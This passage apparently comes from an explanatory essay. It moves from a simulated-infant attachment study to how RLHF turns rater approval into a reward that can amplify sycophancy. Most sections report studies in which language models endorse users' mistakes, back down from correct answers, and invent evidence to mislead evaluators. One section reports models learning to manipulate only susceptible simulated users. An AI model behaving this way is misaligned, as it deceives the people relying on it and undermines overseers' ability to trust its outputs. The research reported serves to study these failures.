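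| Punishing | Stay away when distressed, and explore little so as to meet fewer hazards | Avoidant |

Infants that were better at calming themselves behaved much alike whichever caregiver they had. They explored far out, in cells 5 to 9, and when distressed they stayed there until it passed. This is unsurprising, because an infant with a 20 per cent chance of calming down at each step takes five steps on average, the same as walking back from cell 5, so it has little to gain from a caregiver's help. An infant with a 2 per cent chance has much more to gain, because calming itself takes 50 steps on average and more than half of its bouts of distress would last beyond the point where the penalty is greatest.

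In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied *α* and *β*. Most infants went farther from their caregiver when *β* was higher. Infants that were very sensitive to distress, poor at calming themselves and paired with an inconsistent caregiver hardly left the caregiver. Changing *α*, the weight on environmental relative to social reward, had no clear effect on how far infants went. The researchers suspect that environmental rewards dominated. If so, a caregiver's comfort mattered to these infants mainly because it ended their distress, and much less as a reward in itself.

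The researchers modelled the three policies on the kinds of care that attachment theory already links to the attachment patterns, so the match with those patterns is less impressive than it may look. It shows that a simple learner given that care can develop something like those patterns, but it doesn't show that babies develop them this way. Infants with comforting caregivers and infants with inconsistent ones could also end up in similar positions, so an observer could not reliably tell what kind of care an infant had received from its position alone.

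Researchers cannot use the model to test whether quick responses lead to quieter or more frequent calls, because its infant cannot call. The infant gets comfort by being in the right cell, and it is rewarded for being with the caregiver only when it is distressed. It also starts training by moving at random and only gradually comes to rely on what it has learned, so it tries every option early on, unlike the hungry sparrows. Researchers could add a quiet call and a loud one with different penalties, reward a happy infant for company, and limit how often a distressed one tries the quiet call. They could then see whether the frequency and intensity of calls change in opposite directions.

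The result on self-soothing fits van den Boom's trial, in which coaching the mothers had large effects on babies chosen because they were easily upset. Similar coaching might do less for babies who settle well without help. But the coached babies also became better at soothing themselves, whereas a simulated infant's ability to self-soothe never changes. If good care builds that ability, a child who seems calm by temperament at one year may be calm partly because of how caregivers responded earlier.

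## How human approval becomes a reward for a language model

The researchers who simulated an infant could write its reward as a formula because they decided in advance how much comfort and distress would count. Nobody has such a formula for scoring answers to arbitrary questions. Developers who use RLHF estimate the reward from people's choices between answers, so the estimate includes any bias in those choices.

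### From a rater's choice to a new model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. Suppose the language model produces two answers, one telling the user that this is basically right and the other explaining that muscle cannot turn into fat. A rater compares them and picks the agreeable one.

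The comparison data show which answer the rater chose, but not why. The rater may have shared the misconception or just liked the warmer tone. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, suggests that a single score merges dislike of a false answer with dislike of an answer that interrupts the conversation, and that this could teach models to hide doubt, though nobody has tested this yet.

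*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such choices for an early set of models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train the starting model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the contractors put helpfulness first in the training labels and put the other two first only in the final evaluations.

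The next step is to train the reward model, which gives each answer a number, *r*. The usual way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))]

Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, and it equals the log odds that raters prefer the first answer to the second. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time, its reward is higher by ln(.60/.40) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

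Training reaches this gap by trial and error. After each comparison, the algorithm raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the formula gave to that choice. Less probable choices therefore cause bigger adjustments. Once the gap reaches 0.41, 60 choices of the agreeable answer raise it by 0.4 each and 40 choices of the correction lower it by 0.6 each, so the adjustments cancel and the gap stays there.

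When the developers then adjust the language model, often called the policy at this stage, to raise its scores, they also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training therefore maximises

average reward − *β* × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the *β* in the infant simulation. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answer that the reward model can score accurately, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

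This objective has an exact optimum. If *π*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to a prompt, the best new probability is

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/*β*).

### How a modest preference becomes a habit

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user's mistake about muscle 30 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise, so the odds of agreeing are 30 to 70. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections have another. If the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(1.5), optimisation multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 raised to the power 1/*β*.

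| Penalty *β* | Agreement if raters prefer it 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer the correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.7% |

With the weakest penalty, the model agrees with the mistake far more often than the raters chose agreement. Optimisation keeps moving probability towards the higher-scoring answer until the penalty stops it, so a modest bias among raters can lead the model to give that answer almost every time.

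In the last column, the same process favours honesty, because a slight preference for corrections almost eliminates agreement. This may partly explain why approval training can improve accuracy. The models Ouyang and colleagues trained made up information about half as often as the original model on tasks that required them to use only a supplied text.

The values of *β* in the table are meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues' method skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it has the same optimum, so the raters' bias has the same effect.

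### When optimisation raises agreement and when it does not

Real answers vary in quality, so some agreeing answers score well and others badly. Shapira and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. For any prompt, the change in agreement equals the covariance between agreement and exp(*r*/*β*) across the starting model's answers, divided by the average of exp(*r*/*β*). (Their paper uses *β* for the reciprocal, so a larger *β* there means stronger optimisation.)

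If each answer either agrees with the false belief or does not, the theorem takes a simpler form. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let *M*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/*β*) among those answers and *M*₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / [*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀]

Agreement rises if *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀ and falls if it is smaller. When optimisation is weak, the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is strong, the exponential weights the highest rewards so heavily that a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the direction.

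Their proof includes a case in which stronger optimisation reverses the change in agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, earns 3, so that corrections average 0.3. If the model starts at 30 per cent agreement, mild optimisation with *β* = 2 raises agreement to 34 per cent. Stronger optimisation with *β* = 0.5 cuts it to 7 per cent, because the model shifts to the unusually clear corrections. Strong optimisation can also favour agreement when a few agreeable answers are very appealing, even if corrections score better on average.

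Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), optimisation cannot strengthen an answer the starting model never gives. Similarly, the hungry sparrows hardly ever tried the low posture that would have brought them food. Shapira and colleagues say that a starting model confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true if agreement is extremely rare or optimisation is weak, but in the earlier example with *β* = 0.1, a model that agreed 1 per cent of the time at the start would end up agreeing 37 per cent of the time.

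Shapira and colleagues also asked which preferences create the reward gap. The average gap depends on the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged across pairs of answers, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh a majority for agreement. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, but in the tenth it is so crude that they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet the average reward for agreement is lower than for correction.

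These results assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation. The link between preferences and rewards also assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, or at least that the bias is larger than the formula's error.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unwarranted challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of different sizes.

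The three reward models gave corrections the higher average reward on most prompts, but they gave agreeing answers the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-*N* selection, which draws *N* answers from a model without retraining it and keeps the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time would return an agreeing answer 76 per cent of the time with *N* = 4 and almost always with *N* = 16. In the experiment, larger *N* increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others, as the theory predicts.

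The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. When Shapira and colleagues prompted the model for agreeing answers, they instructed it not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those answers may also have sounded more confident or encouraging. They note that the reward models may have responded partly to this style, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. One of the questions was "What is your favorite color?", with blue as the user's suggestion, and agreeing with that is not really a factual error. Deployed systems also often use much larger reward models than these.

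Answers that agree with the user can get higher rewards because raters like agreement, because raters cannot tell which answer is right, or because the reward model scores answers differently from the people it is supposed to imitate. The difference in reward alone is not enough to tell which of these is responsible.

### Raters who like agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices to see whether people preferred answers that agreed with the user. They used another language model to grade how much each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer.

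| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more validating answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The 60 per cent in the worked example is therefore realistic for some groups of raters. This does not mean they preferred falsehoods that often, because many of the validating answers were right to agree, and the gap was often largest for claims that were true.

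The results differed between datasets when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 per cent in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 per cent in HH-RLHF and −2.3 per cent in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that people generally reward flattery. They also warn that a model trained on a dataset full of true claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons, could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

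Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a rater with a mistaken belief may favour an answer that agrees with it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own conversations, is consistent with this conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and participants, so comparing them doesn't test it.

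People may like agreement even when it does them no good. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which agreeable models made participants more extreme and certain in their attitudes, yet they rated the agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some choices may not express a preference, because people often make up an answer on the spot when asked. Random choices would pull the reward gap towards zero, but the inconsistency they found was skewed in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working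 conditions could shift many raters' judgements the same way, in which case collecting more ratings would not average out the bias. They have proposed tests of this but not yet run them.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

A rater who wants the truth can still reward a falsehood. Suppose that two thirds of raters know nothing about muscle and fat, and pick the confident, agreeable answer 80 per cent of the time. The other third know the subject and pick the correction 80 per cent of the time. Together they choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time, which produces the same reward gap as a group that knows the truth but mildly prefers agreement. More time or better reference material would help the uninformed raters, but might not change the choices of those who prefer agreement.

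*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when training rewards answers that people have trouble checking. On programming tasks, people misjudged the model's work 31.3 per cent of the time before RLHF and 45.7 per cent afterwards. They became more likely to accept incorrect programs, and the model became more convincing without getting better at the task.

The same researchers also trained models on a reward closer to what they wanted. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the effect. However, the result is about persuasive errors in general, and a model can mislead a rater about a program without agreeing with any of the rater's beliefs.

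### Reward models that generalise badly

Even if raters always chose the accurate answer, the reward model would still have to predict their choices on prompts and answers they never saw. It can do this fairly well on familiar material. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose ratings were not in the training data, while the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. But optimisation changes the language model's answers, so the reward model increasingly has to score answers unlike those in its training data. A weaker penalty worsens this problem and also amplifies any bias.

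In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, each on questions where it already gave the correct option the highest reward. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models gave the highest reward to agreeing with it on 24 to 63 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58 per cent.

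They found a similar problem with expressions of doubt. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was blunt than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding the same admission to correct answers made the models 22.6 per cent less accurate at picking them, on average. Training a language model on such rewards would encourage it to stop expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt was justified.

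Fein and colleagues' results do not show where these faults came from. A reward model may favour the user's mistake because its raters did, or because it learned too broad a rule from raters who agreed with users only when the users were right. To tell which, researchers need to have people and reward models judge the same answers.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, rewrote an answer to each to make it more sycophantic, and asked three people which version they preferred. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models scored it higher at a similar overall rate, though often for different questions. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

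The human raters in this experiment therefore cannot explain the AI judges' preference. The evidence against the reward models is weaker for sycophancy than for vagueness and jargon, where the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The rewritten answers also contained plain flattery, such as praise for an insightful question, so the results may not apply to answers that politely endorse a false belief.

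Many developers now use AI judges in place of some human raters, with written instructions about what to reward. Even good instructions may not stop a judge from favoring sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of Gemma, a Google language model, as it followed a set of principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The fitted reward for sycophancy was still positive.

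The grading instructions can also contain the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 values, and again on criteria that emphasised that value's opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for those trained to emphasise the opposites. After ten steps, the gap had been 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

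### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks the result. The program might run tests on code or verify each step of a formal proof. The user's opinion and the answer's tone then affect the reward only if they affect the result.

If the correct answer about muscle earned 1 and the false one 0, optimisation with *β* = 0.1 would reduce agreement with the mistake from 30 per cent to about 0.002 per cent. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checked reward still favours a wrong answer, the likely cause is a badly specified check rather than a bias in people's preferences. For example, a set of tests that misses a common error will reward programs that contain it.

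Checking a model's result also doesn't guarantee that the model will report it honestly. In the earlier example of a repaired program that still fails two tests, the check would detect both failures however positive the model's summary was. But if the reward depends only on the tests, it is the same whether the model mentions the failures or hides them. Likewise, if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, admitting ignorance earns 0, while a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

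Many requests have no answer that a program could check. Among the prompts Ouyang and colleagues collected from users in the early 2020s, about 57 per cent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were classification tasks or questions. To evaluate advice, essays and most conversation, developers still need a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

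## Approval-seeking measured in language models

If a model seeks approval, its answers should change with the user's opinion even when the facts stay the same. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this on five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained partly on human feedback. The assistants are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests.

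### Five assistants in 2023

In one test, the researchers asked assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem. They then repeated the request, adding that the user really liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user liked it or had written it, and more negatively when the user disliked it.

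In another test, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which offers no evidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants sometimes switched to a wrong answer, even after stating high confidence in the right one. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and named India.

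Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when users suggested a wrong answer, even when they said they were really not sure. Llama 2 was the most affected and GPT-4 the least. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes. They could name John Donne as the author of "Song", but if a user credited the poem to Sylvia Plath, they might also credit her in their analysis.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the source of this behaviour in HH-RLHF, one of the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also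 favoured truthful answers. Because the statistical model controlled for truthfulness, the result suggests that raters liked agreement partly for its own sake. But GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, and any errors it made could have made the effects of agreement and truthfulness harder to separate.

The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic had built, on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception outscored a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually outscored the persuasive answer, but for the most plausible misconceptions it lost almost half the time. Human raters were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors probably reflect difficulty in checking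 answers more than a preference for agreement.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers followed users' wrong suggestions less often. But Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

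### Which stage of training adds what

If a model defers to users before anyone has rated its answers, approval cannot be the only cause. For several years researchers disagreed about whether base models, which have only learned to predict text, do this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that it was stronger after further training. That same year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

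Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the lead that the answer already had. They therefore measured the lead and the effect of the suggestion separately:

gap = log *P*(model's own answer) − log *P*(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of .60 and the wrong alternative .20. The gap between their log-probabilities is ln(3), or about 1.1, so a suggestion that pushes toward the alternative by 2 will change the answer. Further training raises the first probability to .96 and lowers the second to .01, which widens the gap to about 4.6. The same push no longer changes the answer. Counting changed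 answers would suggest that the model had become less sycophantic, even though the suggestion had the same push.

The researchers applied these measures to 13 versions of open models from five families, all with seven or eight billion parameters. Each family included a base model and at least one version with further training. Two families also had public versions from intermediate training stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next trains the model on people's or AI judges' preferences between answers, using Rafailov and colleagues' method, which works without a separate reward model.

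For each multiple-choice question, Yao and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct. They attributed the claim to the user, a professor, a stranger, or a stranger who was almost always wrong, and varied how confident it sounded. In a separate test, they sent the claim or a plain objection in a second message, after the model had answered.

Every base model already shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted further for a professor than for the unreliable stranger. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family on each of four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the difference had the same direction in the base and released versions. A model trained to predict text could easily learn this ranking, since a professor's answer is often right.

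Some of this apparent deference came from repetition alone. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all the effect of the professor's claim. Any measure of sycophancy without this control will therefore count some priming as deference.

Training after the base stage widened the gap between a model's top two answers by a factor of two to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the other. Because of the wider gap, the released models changed their answers less often when the claim came before the question, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly. The wider gap would also make a wrong answer harder for a user to correct.

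The results were quite different when the user objected after the model had answered.

| What the user wrote | Base models | Versions with further training |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong claim before the question | Moved towards it, more for credible sources | Ranked sources much the same way, but changed fewer answers |
| "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", after a correct answer | Mostly kept the answer | Dropped it on over half of the least firmly held answers, and on 6 to 52% of the firmest fifth |
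| "I think the answer is" a wrong option, after a correct answer | Varied: Mistral kept its firmest answers, while Llama switched about half the time however firm the answer | Switched on 61 to 100% of questions |

Most of the released models usually changed even their firmest answers once the user named an alternative. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers, and the released Mistral and Llama models changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter and resisted better than its base model, so further training does not have to produce this behaviour.

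Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from predicting text, while backing down in conversation comes from later training. The second conclusion is harder to tie to approval. In the Tülu-3 family, models backed down most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, whereas in OLMo-2 preference training increased backing down. Only Tülu-3 provides evidence that backing down begins with supervised fine-tuning, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn and the other families had no intermediate versions.

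Approval could still have contributed through the example answers. People choose or write these because they consider them good, and a model that imitates polite apologies may learn to apologise even when it was right. The study cannot test this explanation because it does not separate the components of each training stage.

These results weaken the claim that approval training creates sycophancy, but it could still strengthen sycophancy that is already there. Shapira and colleagues showed that optimisation amplifies only answers that the starting model sometimes gives, and a base model that leans towards the user's claim will give many answers that agree with it. Learning theorists explained crying similarly, saying that tiredness produced the first whimper and attention affected how often it recurred.

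Other research from 2026 doesn't fit this division neatly. One group cited by Yao and colleagues found that small base models gave up about half their answers after a challenge that gave no reason. Another found that models' tendency to back down increased mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter a model chose, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering or write long answers.

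### Advice and the user's self-image

People often ask chatbots for advice. They may not state a belief, and their question may have no correct answer to compare with the model's. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face". The sociologist Erving Goffman used this term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them.

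The researchers tested 11 models between March and September 2025. They compared the models' answers with human-written ones for 3,027 requests for advice, and used GPT-4o to judge three behaviours.

| Behaviour in general advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

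A second comparison of models with people used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the community had judged to be at fault. Across both sets, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did.

The size of that gap depends on which people the models are compared with. The human answers to the Reddit posts were the top-voted comments in threads where users had condemned the poster. A friend replying in private would probably have been gentler. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation can be comforting and that indirectness may be polite, so the right rate for either is not necessarily zero.

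Their test of moral conflicts avoids most of these problems. It used 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from both sides, and the models had to judge whether the writer of each post was in the wrong. Whatever its moral standard, a model should rarely clear both sides of the same conflict, but on average the models did so in 48 per cent of pairs. However, GPT-4o wrote the wrongdoer's version, and if it left out damaging details, some of these verdicts may have been fair judgements of two different stories.

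The models also varied widely around the average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both sides in 15 per cent of pairs and GPT-5 in 22 per cent, while Llama-3-8B did so in 68 per cent. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better.

Cheng and colleagues found much smaller differences between preferred and rejected answers in preference data than they had found between models and people. On advice questions, 38 per cent of the answers raters preferred were validating, compared with 33 per cent of those they rejected. Raters also slightly favoured indirect answers. Optimisation can enlarge a modest preference, so these data might help explain why models validate so much. Raters showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's framing, so the data do not explain why models accept it so readily. That tendency could plausibly come from a habit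 of building on whatever the prompt asserts, like the one Yao and colleagues found in base models.

### More approval without more correct answers

Besides agreeing with people, a model can win approval by making a wrong answer look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, whose programming results came up earlier, also tested this with questions about long passages. Its 35 evaluators had three minutes to read a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its supporting argument. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to be careful.

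After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the model was barely more accurate. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points when the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and by 6.0 points when it was trained on judgements of this specific task. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points.

The model's wrong answers were more persuasive after RLHF. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 65.1 per cent of them, up from 41.0 per cent before RLHF. The evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. According to their feedback, the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. Its programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones were more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests.

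The size of the effect probably depends on the conditions. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. In the programming task, people did not give the reward directly. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. That part of the study is therefore evidence about rewards that imitate hurried checking.

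### Rewards from users

Paid raters usually have instructions and some reason to follow them. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may only be showing that the response pleased them, and companies can collect such clicks from millions of people.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as an example of giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

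OpenAI also acknowledged that its user trials had looked favourable and that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The episode does show that a model can do well in user trials because it is sycophantic, which is the fault the developer needs to find.

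In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a more selective form of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else. An evaluation that averaged over all users could easily miss this.

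This is the same pattern as the discriminated operant in the infant studies, where a baby fusses mainly in front of the person who turns back. The models' cue was a sign that the user was susceptible. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often feedback from real users produces it.

There is some evidence that widely used models treat users differently, though more mildly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages with claims that needed correction or qualification, and varied whether the user seemed open to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. Raters in the preference datasets also had a stronger preference for validating answers when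 the user seemed closed to disagreement. Training on these preferences could therefore have contributed to the difference, but the study did not test this directly.

Many assistants now store a profile of each user and add it to the prompt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message also raised inappropriate agreement, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

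The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The users and profiles were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of behavior in ordinary use.

### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

Rewards from users will encourage sycophancy only if users like sycophantic answers. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to agree, one mildly and one strongly. The table leaves out the mildly sycophantic version.

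| Test | Objective | No special instructions | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general-knowledge questions, without pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argued for another answer | 82% | 60% | 9% |
| Matched the user's opinion on language research (50% is neutral) | 55% | 72% | 90% |
| Cleared both sides of a moral conflict | 19% | 25% | 63% |
| Gave more positive feedback when the user liked the work (50% is neutral) | 65% | 95% | 90% |

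The instructions hardly affected what the model could answer without pressure, but they strongly affected whether it kept to a correct answer when pressed. In the feedback test from Sharma and colleagues, the ordinary version was about as biased as the one instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

In the first of two experiments with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Participants also rated the objective version the least respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful.

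Neither of the two versions made more sycophantic than usual scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on respect, satisfaction or trust. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Alternatively, a model that already agrees often may gain little further approval from extra flattery.

Naveed and Fain point out that they did not vary tone and agreement separately, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. The questions were also matters of opinion, so participants never had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasing one, and the study cannot show that people prefer wrong answers. It does show that a developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the one that best kept to correct answers under pressure.

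There is less evidence that people return to sycophantic models. In a companion study that Cheng's group published in *Science* in 2026, people said they were more willing to use sycophantic models again, but this shows only what they intended to do. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others, but each conversation had a limit of seven turns. To measure whether people return, researchers would have to let them choose between models over weeks.

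The harms of sycophancy may not be obvious to someone rating an answer. According to The Decoder, the *Science* study found that people endorsed users' actions 39 per cent of the time and that 11 models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often. Naveed and Fain report that, in the same study, sycophantic answers made people more confident that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions. The user, like a parent whose baby stops crying, gets relief at once and may not connect it with a later problem.

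The drawbacks do not appear in every task. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people each revised two short emails with one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were complaints about a wrong pair of headphones and a noisy neighbour, which many people can write well enough without frank criticism.

### The same models in apps and through an API

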